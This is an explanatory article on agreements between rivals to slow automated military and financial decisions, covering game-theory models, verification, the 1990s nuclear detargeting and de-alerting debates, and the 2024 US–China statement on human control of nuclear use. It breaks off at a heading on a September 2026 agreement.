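# Agreements Between Rivals to Slow Automated Decisions

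## What it means for rivals to slow their automated decisions together

In an agreement to slow automated decisions, rivals accept a common limit on how fast, or how far, their machines may act without a person. The rivals may be states, armed forces, companies or stock exchanges. In the simplest case, there are two rivals, and each would rather leave a grave decision to people, who can notice when a machine has made an error. Each would do so if it could be sure that the other did the same. Because neither can be sure, each has a reason to automate as a precaution, and both may end up with machines making a decision that neither wanted to hand over.

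Each side fears a gap in *decision tempo*, meaning how quickly a system or organisation moves from receiving information to acting on it. A force that waits for people to decide may lose to one that does not, even if the faster side makes worse decisions. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, warns that this pressure could lead militaries to remove people from decisions even where they would prefer to keep them involved.

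Automated forces could react to one another so fast that fighting escalates before people can step in. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and rebounded within minutes. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators responded to such crashes with circuit breakers that suspend trading in a share, but that battlefields have no equivalent. In a December 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that a speed limit on warfare was an appealing idea, but that he did not know how to put it into practice.

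### Three forms of restraint

Rules meant to slow automated decisions take three forms. A *human checkpoint* stops an automated process until a person approves the next step. For example, a drone can find a target but cannot fire until an operator gives the command. A *minimum delay* requires a set time to pass before an action, whether a person or a machine decides, as when an exchange holds every incoming order for a fixed fraction of a second. A *triggered halt* is a pause that starts automatically when a measured quantity crosses an agreed threshold, as when trading in a share stops because its price has moved too far.

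Checkpoints are useful because a person can bring in knowledge from outside the system. One night in September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radars showed nothing. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction.

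A different officer might have trusted the screen, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that a future Petrov, overconfident in a more capable system, would leave the judgement to it. An operator who approves whatever appears formally meets the requirement of a checkpoint but defeats its purpose. For this reason, some people in debates about autonomous weapons demand *meaningful human control*, a disputed standard under which a person must understand what a weapon does and be able to change it, not just formally approve it.

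Delays and halts take effect without relying on anyone's judgement in the moment. A delay gives people time to notice a mistake, but it also holds up good decisions as long as bad ones. A halt lets ordinary business run at full speed, but somebody has to choose beforehand which quantity to watch and how large a change should trigger the halt.

### Two payoff tables

Whether rivals can keep any of these rules depends on what each would gain by *defection*, which means breaking an agreement, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) set out two possibilities, beginning with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing.

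The table below puts two rivals, A and B, in the hunters' position. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative, but their order follows Jervis's.

**Stag hunt**

| | B keeps a person in the decision | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a person in the decision** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A automates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

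If A is certain that B will keep a person in the decision, A does best by doing the same, since 4 beats 3. If A is certain that B will automate, A does best by automating too, since 2 beats 0. Both matching outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning neither side can do better by changing course alone. Both sides would prefer that they each keep a person in the decision, but they can still get stuck automating.

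A's choice depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to B keeping a person in the decision. A's average payoff is 4*p* if it keeps its own person and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it automates. Keeping the person is better only when *p* exceeds two-thirds. So a government that wants the agreement to work above all else will still break it if it puts the chance of the other side's compliance at 60 percent. Jervis adds that suspicion leads to more suspicion, because a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them grounds to doubt him.

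The threshold depends on the payoffs. If A could survive being the only one to keep the rule, so that the 0 becomes a 1, the necessary confidence drops from two-thirds to one-half. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited was the main cause of the problem, and that a state able to absorb a betrayal can wait to see what its rival does instead of moving first. Horowitz similarly argues that the surer a nuclear state is that enough of its arsenal would survive a first strike to retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed.

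Making mutual automation worse also lowers the threshold. If the 2s become 1s, it again falls to one-half. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) relies on this point in discussing a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that such a race would be so dangerous for everyone in it that checks on compliance could support cooperation even if they were far from perfect.

The second table differs from the stag hunt in one payoff. The reward for being the only side to automate rises from 3 to 5, which is now more than either side gets from mutual restraint.

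**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B keeps a person in the decision | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a person in the decision** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A automates** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by automating, whatever B does. If B keeps the rule, A gets 5 instead of 4, and if B breaks it, A gets 2 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both automate and get 2 each, though they would have had 4 each if both had kept the rule.

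Reassurance could solve the stag hunt, but it doesn't help here on its own. If A is certain that B will keep its promise, A can get 5 by breaking its own. The rivals need a way to detect defection and a penalty for it. A penalty of 2 for a lone cheater reduces the 5 to 3 and turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, though the penalty has to be heavier if the cheater has a fair chance of escaping notice. The rivals may be able to punish each other without a court. Jervis notes that defection is the only rational choice when the game is played once, but not when it repeats indefinitely, since each side can then answer a betrayal in the next round. This wouldn't work if a surprise advantage were large enough to settle the contest, because the victim would have no way to respond.

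Scholars disagree about whether competition in AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a positive multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The paper treats strategic defeat as an immediate risk and unsafe AI as a more distant one, and the formula has no term for an accident that harms both countries. *The Manhattan Trap* focuses on that shared harm and models the race as a stag hunt. The disagreement is over how much winning alone is worth to a government after accounting for the chance that its own AI will cause that harm.

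*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a model with features of both. A country that holds back alone is exposed. Both countries are better off if both hold back, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. Monitoring can make the agreement hold, but even then mutual racing remains an equilibrium. This mixed model seems the safest assumption for most military cases, because a government rarely knows its rival's payoffs and may not have thought through its own. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum ranked the outcomes in which Britain built, Russia built, or both built, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

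### Reassurance, detection and time

Governments that mainly need reassurance can use a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step, such as notification or a hotline, that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. Such measures became prominent in the Cold War, and they appeal to adversaries that share an interest in avoiding a war neither intends. Horowitz sees that shared interest in the 2024 statement by the American and Chinese presidents on human control of nuclear weapons. But as Jervis points out, even leaders who sincerely accept the present arrangement cannot commit their successors to it.

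When parties could gain by cheating, they need *verification*, a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. No method catches every violation. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, adopts the standard of the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who asked only that a country detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the cheater its benefit. Mittelsteadt adds that weaker checks can still help, because a government unsure whether it would be caught may decide not to cheat.

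Nitze's test compares detection time with breakout time. *Detection time* runs from the start of a violation until the other side knows of it. *Breakout time* is how long a party needs to go from compliance to a usable forbidden capability. If detection takes a month and breakout takes a year, the other side has eleven months to protest, impose sanctions or build up its own forces. If detection still takes a month but breakout takes a week, the other side learns of the violation three weeks after the violator has the capability.

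Nuclear inspectors plan around this comparison. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming the necessary plants already exist. The 2022 edition of its glossary gives seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. An earlier edition, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center quotes, said detection time should roughly match these figures in countries where the agency had not ruled out hidden nuclear activity.

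The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb, a political yardstick. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the interim agreement of 2013 and about twelve months under the full deal. By June 2020, after the United States had withdrawn and Iran had begun to exceed the limits, estimates had fallen to three to six months. These figures cover only the production of material, and former American officials thought that building the weapon itself could take about another year. The figures also don't measure intent. Iran's breakout time shrank while the US State Department judged that its leaders had not decided to build a bomb.

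### Why autonomy is harder to count than missiles

Uranium and missiles suit this kind of reckoning because they are physical and take time to make. Cold War negotiators made use of that. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that several treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check.

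A human approval step gives inspectors no physical part to look for, because the same drone can attack under remote control or choose its own targets, depending on its software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that inspectors could enforce a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles by looking for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and he does not expect them to give these up soon. A rule that forbids only autonomous attack would leave the visible parts unchanged, so inspectors could not use them to check compliance.

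Inspectors could ask to read the software. The usual view is that they would have to see all of it, because any hidden part might contain a program that can fire the weapon. Mittelsteadt describes this view and tries to find a way around the requirement. Armed forces have strong reasons to refuse, because a rival that studies the code may find weaknesses to exploit. Even experts sometimes can't understand programs produced by machine learning.

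Even if a state allowed the inspection and passed, it could load a different version of the software after the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth stress that updating software across a whole force is far easier than building more missiles or enrichment plants. Breakout time, which is months for a country starting from low-enriched uranium, could shrink to the time an upload takes. The change might go undetected until the next inspection, or until the weapons were used in combat. Altmann concludes that nobody can practically confirm in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack by itself, so he relies instead on records that inspectors would examine after an attack.

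Rules about outward behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel, are easier to police, although a software update can change behaviour too. Limits on AI in *nuclear command and control*, the people, sensors, communications and procedures used to warn of nuclear attack and to order and release nuclear weapons, are among the hardest to police. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but Scharre and Lamberth expect that an adversary could not observe whether a state was respecting these limits.

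## Detargeting pledges and proposals to take nuclear missiles off alert

In 1994 the American and Russian presidents pledged to change the target coordinates in their missiles' computers, though neither could verify that the other had done so. *Detargeting* changes where a missile would fly but leaves it as ready to launch as before. *De-alerting* goes further by making a missile slower to launch, for example by removing its warhead. The time crews would need to reverse this physical work sets a minimum delay before launch.

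Both ideas came from worry about how quickly the two countries were prepared to fire. Under a policy of *launch on warning*, a country fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads land. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) puts the available time at as little as 15 minutes if the attack came from submarines nearby. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, quotes an American timetable from a group that included a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Warning teams may have three minutes to judge whether an attack is real. Commanders may then have thirty seconds to brief the president, who has at most twelve minutes to decide.

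### The 1994 pledge

Boris Yeltsin proposed detargeting in 1993, and he and Bill Clinton announced it at their Moscow summit on 14 January 1994. In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, they promised to order that all strategic missiles under their command "will not be targeted" by 30 May 1994. They added that the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries. The two-sentence pledge includes no inspections and no limit on how quickly either side could retarget its missiles.

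How the United States detargeted each missile depended on the age of the missile's computer. The Trident I and Trident II submarine missiles and the land-based Peacekeeper did not need to hold any targeting information. The older Minuteman III did, because its computer needs a constant alignment reference, so crews gave it coordinates in the open ocean. *Mutual Detargeting*, by the research group Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes these arrangements and estimates that crews could restore the old targets in "seconds to minutes". A Defense Department report of 31 May 1994, which appears in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*, counted 500 Minuteman IIIs with ocean coordinates.

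The best account of Russian detargeting comes from Bruce Blair, a former member of the US Strategic Air Command who studied Russian nuclear command at the Brookings Institution. In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (Blair 1997), he told a congressional subcommittee that the Russians had put their missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in memory. The General Staff could re-aim every silo-based missile in ten seconds with one order over a computer network. Submarines may have needed longer. *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative* (Waller 1997) quotes a Russian admiral who said their missiles could be re-aimed in an hour without returning to port.

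American commanders could accept the pledge because they gave up so little by doing so. Kristensen and McKinzie quote Strategic Command describing detargeting as an "easy-to-reverse action" that had political potential and did not affect deterrence or war fighting.

### A claim nobody could check

Clinton regularly cited the detargeting pledge in his speeches. In his State of the Union address on 24 January 1995, he said that no Russian missile was pointing at the children of America. The next day, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It was an American scientific probe sent to study the northern lights, and the Norwegians had notified Moscow weeks before, but the crews did not recognize it. For the first time, officers activated the case from which Yeltsin could order a nuclear launch. Blair and colleagues recount that the crews needed about eight minutes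 to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea.

By June 1997, Representative Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania had a list of 130 occasions on which President Clinton had claimed that no Russian missiles were aimed at the United States. During the House debate on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Weldon proposed that the president certify whether the United States could verify by technical means where a Russian missile was aimed. The president would also have to state how long retargeting took and whether a missile would return to an American target if launched by accident. Weldon said that the Defense Department had already told Congress it could not verify the pledge. He also submitted a television interview in which General Igor Sergeyev, then head of Russia's land-based missile forces, said that neither side had a verification system and that they relied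 on "total confidence".

Ron Dellums of California, who spoke against the amendment, agreed that the United States had no way to check the pledge. But he objected that Weldon was asking the president to certify things nobody could certify, and he preferred to ask for a report. The chairman judged that the noes had won the voice vote, then postponed the recorded vote Weldon demanded.

Supporters' better argument was that a missile launched by mistake would no longer reach a strategic target, as the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* summarises it. Blair agreed that an American missile would land in the ocean, but he told Congress that a Russian missile would switch back to its main wartime target at launch. If he was right, detargeting protected Russians from an American accident but not Americans from a Russian one, although Clinton had presented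 it to American voters as making their children safer. Blair conceded that nobody outside Russia knew for sure what its forces had done.

Verification matters less when the purpose of detargeting is to limit the harm from an accidental launch. A government gains almost nothing if a missile it launches by accident hits a foreign city, so it has little reason to secretly break a pledge to aim its missiles at the ocean. It might have a strong reason to break a pledge that slowed a deliberate launch, but the 1994 pledge barely did that.

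### The pledge with China

The United States and China, which issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, had agreed on their own detargeting pledge in 1998. An earlier attempt failed in 1997, before President Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington. *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998) reported that China had insisted on a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. American officials refused, partly because Japan and other Asian allies relied on American nuclear protection. They also considered no-first-use promises meaningless and impossible to verify, although the same objection applied to the detargeting pledge they wanted.

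In 1994 China had agreed with Russia on both no-first-use and detargeting. With the United States it eventually settled for detargeting alone, which Clinton and Jiang announced in Beijing on 27 June 1998. According to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*, Clinton said that the agreement "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental nuclear launch, and that the American position on first use had not changed. The first claim was wrong, because detargeting can change where a stray missile lands but does not prevent the launch. Clinton's spokesman had been more modest eleven days earlier, saying in the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1998) that such a pledge lent deterrence "some measure of stability".

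At a Department of Defense briefing on 7 July (DoD, 1998), a reporter said he understood that the United States and China had not worked out any details, and asked whether they might visit each other's arsenals. The spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, replied that he was "not up on the details" and that it would not be surprising if some were unresolved, since the president had been home for only three days. Asked whether American forces would have to do anything to comply, Bacon said they had been detargeted since 1994 and were not aimed at any country, so by his account the United States had promised China something it was already doing.

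The two governments reaffirmed the pledge in 2009. In 2000, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had declared that they targeted no state, but Kristensen and McKinzie point out that the five left this out of their 2010 joint statement.

### Delays that take physical work

De-alerting had a large-scale precedent. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush ordered American strategic bombers off alert, and crews put the bombers' nuclear weapons into storage. He also took 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines off alert, all of which were already due to be eliminated under a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev responded a week later by deactivating more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. Bush had avoided negotiations because he expected them to take too long.

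Other nuclear forces also became slower to use. NATO lengthened the preparation time for its nuclear-capable aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002. Britain said in 1998 that its submarine on patrol would need days of notice to fire. The US Air Force took the B-1B bomber out of the nuclear war plan in 1997, but kept a plan to return it within six months.

Blair and colleagues wanted to extend such delays to the missiles that remained on alert. Their simplest proposal was to pin open the switches that let a missile's engines ignite, as crews had done with the Minuteman IIs. To undo this, someone would have to enter each silo, remove the pins and close the switches by hand. Removing the warheads would delay a launch much longer. Russian experts objected that their country lacked the space to store them, and considered disabling the silo lids instead. Without the device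 that normally produces high-pressure gas to help open a lid, crews would need a large crane.

About half of the American submarines at sea were already on *modified alert*, meaning their crews needed about 18 hours of work, such as taking flood plates off the launch tubes, before they could fire. Blair and colleagues proposed keeping all of them at least 24 hours from launch. American crews could add to the delay by removing the missiles' guidance systems and storing them on board, but Russian crews could not do this because they had no access to their missiles from inside the submarine.

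Blair and colleagues proposed checking these steps mainly with satellites and the random inspections that the START I arms treaty then allowed. They also suggested electronic seals that would reveal whether someone had put a removed part back into a missile. Each seal would transmit its condition by encrypted satellite link, so inspectors would not have to return to every silo.

In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critique from the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, Bailey and Barish (1998) doubted nearly all of this. The table compares the main proposals with their objections.

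| Step | Time to reverse | Proposed check | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin open the ignition switches | Hours | Random visits to silos | Virtually impossible to verify, since a hidden backup could bypass the pins |
| Disable the silo lids | Longer, if crews need a crane | Random visits to silos | Explosives could open the lids quickly |
| Store the warheads elsewhere | Days to weeks | Satellites, and inspections of the empty missiles | Spare warheads could exist, and storage sites would make good targets |
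| Keep submarines a day from launch | About 24 hours | Satellite counts in port, with new arrangements needed at sea | No means of verification |

Some of the objections are stronger than others. A missile that an inspector finds without warheads will stay that way for days, and Bailey and Barish accept that an outside observer could see crews putting the warheads back. Finding a safety pin in place gives an inspector much less assurance that it will still be there the next morning. Verification is hardest for submarines at sea, because a navy that let inspectors find them would give up the concealment that protects them.

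### The race to re-alert

The main objection to de-alerting concerns what would happen in a crisis. Bailey and Barish argue that missiles that cannot be fired quickly make inviting targets. An aggressor could use weapons it had hidden, or had re-alerted faster than its rival, to destroy them before they were ready to launch. The temptation to do so would be greatest when tension was high and each side expected the other to attack first. The United States might hesitate to re-alert for fear of provoking an attack, leaving its forces exposed for longer. In peacetime, both sides would practise re-alerting quickly and might neglect safety to do it.

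The Pentagon took a similar position in 1999, when Assistant Secretary Ted Warner testified to Congress that many de-alerting measures were not verifiable. He said that verifiable measures, such as removing warheads, could set off "a dangerous chain of events" when a country reversed them in a crisis. Both problems arise because a rival can verify only the steps it can see, and it can also see those steps being reversed.

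Kristensen and McKinzie call the critics' argument about a re-alerting race a straw man. They point out that the United States and Russia already planned to raise their readiness in a crisis by sending more submarines to sea and loading nuclear weapons onto bombers. The other side would notice and might do the same, so such a race was possible even with forces on high alert. They also prefer "a re-alerting race that takes three months" to one that takes three hours, because the slower race would give leaders time to think.

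They go too far in their first reply when they treat the two races as equally dangerous. In 2012 either country could have fired roughly 900 warheads immediately while it prepared the rest. A country that had taken everything off alert would begin the race with nothing ready to launch. But for missiles in fixed silos, the protection that readiness gives depends heavily on launching on warning, which could turn a false alarm into a war.

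### When one side is faster

A simple timeline helps test the claim that slower is safer. Suppose two rivals, A and B, have taken all their missiles off alert. A starts restoring its force first and needs only two-thirds as long as B. The illustrative figures below compare a slow race to put the missiles back on alert with a fast one, in which each day of the slow race becomes two minutes.

| Event | Slow race | Fast race |
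|---|---|---|
| A starts to re-alert | Day 0 | Minute 0 |
| B notices and starts | Day 10 | Minute 20 |
| A is ready | Day 60 | Minute 120 |
| B is ready | Day 100 | Minute 200 |

In the slow race, B has 50 days' warning before A can attack with its full force, compared with 100 minutes in the fast race. Fifty days is long enough for leaders to talk, inspect a disputed site or call in other governments, which supports Kristensen and McKinzie. But A's lead also grows with the delay, from 80 minutes to 40 days, which supports Bailey and Barish. If B restores its missiles at a steady rate, about 56 percent of them are ready when A finishes in either race, so slowing everything down by the same factor gives B more time to think but doesn't improve its military position.

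The result changes if B always needs a day to notice, perhaps because it must wait for a satellite image or an inspection. In the fast race, A is ready 22 hours before B knows anything has happened. In the slow race, B notices on day 1 and has about two-thirds of its missiles ready when A finishes. So a delay of weeks can make inspections useful, while a delay of a few hours may give a cheater an undetected head start.

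Whether a country would use a lead over its rival depends on what the rival could still do after an attack. Kristensen and McKinzie calculated the result of a surprise strike in 2012 if the victim had taken all its strategic weapons off alert. They estimated that 37 warheads on Russian silo-based missiles would survive an American attack, and 88 on American ones would survive a Russian attack. Thirty-seven Russian warheads on American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. Kristensen and McKinzie concluded that attacking first would still be suicidal.

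The same study describes a less reassuring hypothetical case. Two countries have ten missiles each, with ten warheads on every missile. One strikes first and has a 95 percent chance of destroying each enemy missile. If each missile's fate is independent of the others', the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. That leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one missile survives to hit up to ten cities. Kristensen and McKinzie consider that risk unacceptable to any attacker. In peacetime it surely would be, but a leader convinced that the enemy will strike tomorrow might prefer a 60 percent chance of escaping retaliation to the danger of waiting.

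De-alerting is easier to check while arsenals are large, because small violations would not make a disarming strike possible. The study estimates that in 2012 the United States would have needed 516 warheads to attack Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia would have needed 943 to attack America's, so hiding a few dozen would not have been enough. In the ten-missile example, the attacker uses only 20 warheads, which fit on two missiles. Deep cuts would therefore require much better inspections.

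The safest arrangement lets each side keep some weapons that the other cannot find. Blair and colleagues designed their plan this way. The United States would have kept up to 576 warheads aboard six hidden submarines that would need a day to prepare for launch. If A destroyed every silo in B, B's submarines could still retaliate the next day, so A would gain little from its lead in the race. Bailey and Barish worried that a first strike might cripple the leaders and communications that submarines depend on for their orders, and a longer delay would make that worse. The plan also suited the United States better than Russia, which in 1997 usually had only two missile submarines on patrol. For several years around 2002, Russia could not maintain continuous patrols, and its leaders would have had more to fear from delaying the launch of its silo-based missiles.

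### Alert forces after the pledges

The detargeting pledges left the missiles on alert. Barack Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to work with Russia to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert", but his administration kept the existing arrangements in its 2010 review, giving the usual reason that an adversary might attack before re-alerting was complete. Two former heads of Strategic Command, James Cartwright and Eugene Habiger, publicly supported de-alerting after leaving the post.

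In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie estimated that the United States had about 920 warheads on alert and Russia about 890. Nearly all of America's 450 land-based missiles could launch within five minutes of the president's order, and the submarines on alert could launch within 15. Russian practice was harder to establish. A Russian commander said in 2009 that at least 96 percent of his missile systems could be ready within several dozen seconds. But retired Russian officers privately described lower readiness to Kristensen and McKinzie, who estimated that only about 15 percent of one older type of mobile missile was on alert.

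The proposal would begin with a limited step, in which the United States took two-thirds of its Minuteman IIIs off alert and Russia did the same with all its SS-19s, an ageing type of silo-based missile. The United States would still have 660 warheads ready to fire, and Russia would have 700. Inspectors could gain experience while neither side depended on the new system for its survival.

These counts describe forces in 2012 and do not show how many missiles either country keeps on alert in 2026. Both countries kept the details of their postures secret, so even then the totals were outside estimates based on official statements, treaty data and conversations with retired officers.

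## The US–China statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The detargeting pledges of the 1990s had dealt instead with where missiles were aimed. According to the White House transcript *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. Asked how urgent the danger was, Sullivan said he did not believe that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI.

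The statement calls for human control only over the decision to use the weapons. It sets no minimum delay, provides for no inspections and does not define control.

### Three accounts of one meeting

Each government published its own account of the meeting, and China published two. The shorter is *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Less than four hours later, a ministry spokesperson gave more detail in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

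| Account | Human control over nuclear use | Caution in developing military AI | Need to address AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "Affirmed" | Included | Included |
| Chinese readout | "Stressed", otherwise the same words | Absent | Absent |
| Chinese spokesperson's account | "Affirmed", otherwise the same words | Included | Included |

The spokesperson's account makes it unlikely that Beijing accepted the nuclear point but rejected the broader one on military AI, though the first Chinese text alone could give that impression. The English texts match almost word for word on nuclear weapons, which suggests that the two sides had agreed on the wording beforehand.

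The agreed phrase does not mention AI, although it appears in a passage about AI in all three accounts. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, adds the contrast by reporting that the leaders called for human control "instead of AI". Leaving the term out has the advantage that neither government can escape the pledge by arguing over what AI is, since a simple mechanism that fired missiles whenever a sensor tripped would break it just as an advanced AI system would. But the phrase gives no guidance on AI that helps a person decide.

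### How the two sides got there

The idea had circulated for years. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began unofficial talks on AI and security in 2019. There, former officials and scholars can try out wording that their governments are not ready to adopt. China's government set out its concerns in a 2021 position paper on military AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the paper's warnings about strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts.

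Official diplomacy followed in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to work on AI risk. Their officials held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. That month Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match a commitment to human control that the United States, Britain and France had already made. Relations then worsened. In July China suspended its talks with Washington on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. In September, at an international summit in Seoul, China declined to endorse a document on military AI that included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons.

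A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed since Seoul. Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing and added only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

The difference in wording may be part of the explanation. The Seoul document called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. A government that wanted to keep its options open on early warning, or to avoid discussing it, could accept the Lima statement more easily than the Seoul document.

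### What the Lima wording leaves to machines

A leader who decides whether to use nuclear weapons depends on work that others have already done and needs others to carry out the order. The table shows the sequence of steps for a country that thinks it is under attack.

| Step | What happens | Does the Lima wording require a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch | No |
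| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and how large it is | No |
| Options | Planners present the leader with possible responses | No |
| Order | The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Release | Crews check that the order is genuine and launch the weapons | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the statements cover release, because a government could argue that once a person has given the order, a machine that transmits it and fires the missiles is merely carrying out a human decision. But such a machine would replace the crews, who might notice that an order made no sense.

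The gaps at the start of the sequence matter more, because a leader can keep full authority over the order and still be misled. Suppose that a real attack happens on one night in 100,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights it will produce about 100 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is only about 1 percent. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

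A separate set of radars with the same accuracy would confirm nearly every real attack but only one false alarm in 1,000, provided that its errors are independent of the first system's. If both systems report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 91 percent. But if one AI program interprets the data from both and misreads both in the same way, their agreement adds almost nothing, and the chance is still about 1 percent, though a president who sees both reports could easily believe it is 91 percent.

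The ground radars gave Stanislav Petrov something close to such an independent check. A country could automate both the satellites' and the radars' assessments, send the result straight to its leader and still comply with the Lima wording.

Automating some of this work could strengthen human control. In the American timetable described earlier, software that cut the three-minute assessment to one minute could give the president fourteen minutes to decide instead of twelve. This would be a gain only if the software was at least as good at spotting false alarms as the people it replaced. A ban on all AI in warning systems would lose this benefit, but a rule that each warning must rest on separately processed sources would keep most of it and directly address the problem of shared errors.

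The wording also doesn't specify when the person must decide. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leaders was lost, a small crew in a deep bunker could send the launch orders. Soviet designers had also considered a version with no crew. A leader who switched on that version could say that a human had decided days earlier, on conditions set in advance. Critics would reply that nobody had control at the moment that mattered, and the Lima statement is consistent with both readings.

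### Other governments' promises

Several Western commitments are worded more broadly than the Lima statement. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States jointly made a similar promise at that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain had also said in June 2022 that it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems.

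"Informing" covers warning, assessment and options, and "executing" covers release. The weak word is "critical", because a military could decide that a program which filters satellite data is a convenience and that the only critical action is an officer's approval of its conclusion. If the officer cannot see what the program discarded, the approval may add very little.

Congress wrote a narrower principle into a defence law in December 2024, five weeks after Lima. The law states that it is American policy for AI not to compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement of positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This goes further than the Lima statement on the release of weapons, but it does not keep AI out of early warning, where the military wanted to use it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had said in October 2024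 that AI would improve commanders' decision-making but must never make decisions for them.

Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, took no part in the Lima statement. Its absence matters to both signatories because a Chinese promise does not reassure an American president who worries about Russian automation, and China will also see any step the United States takes in response to Russia.

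In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against and more than 40 abstained. The United States voted against it, although its own policy already promised human control. A government can favour a principle and still resist letting states without nuclear weapons define it, especially when the definition might cover warning and communications systems that it keeps secret. The vote shows wide support for a norm among countries without nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence of what the nuclear powers would accept.

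### The September 2026 agreement

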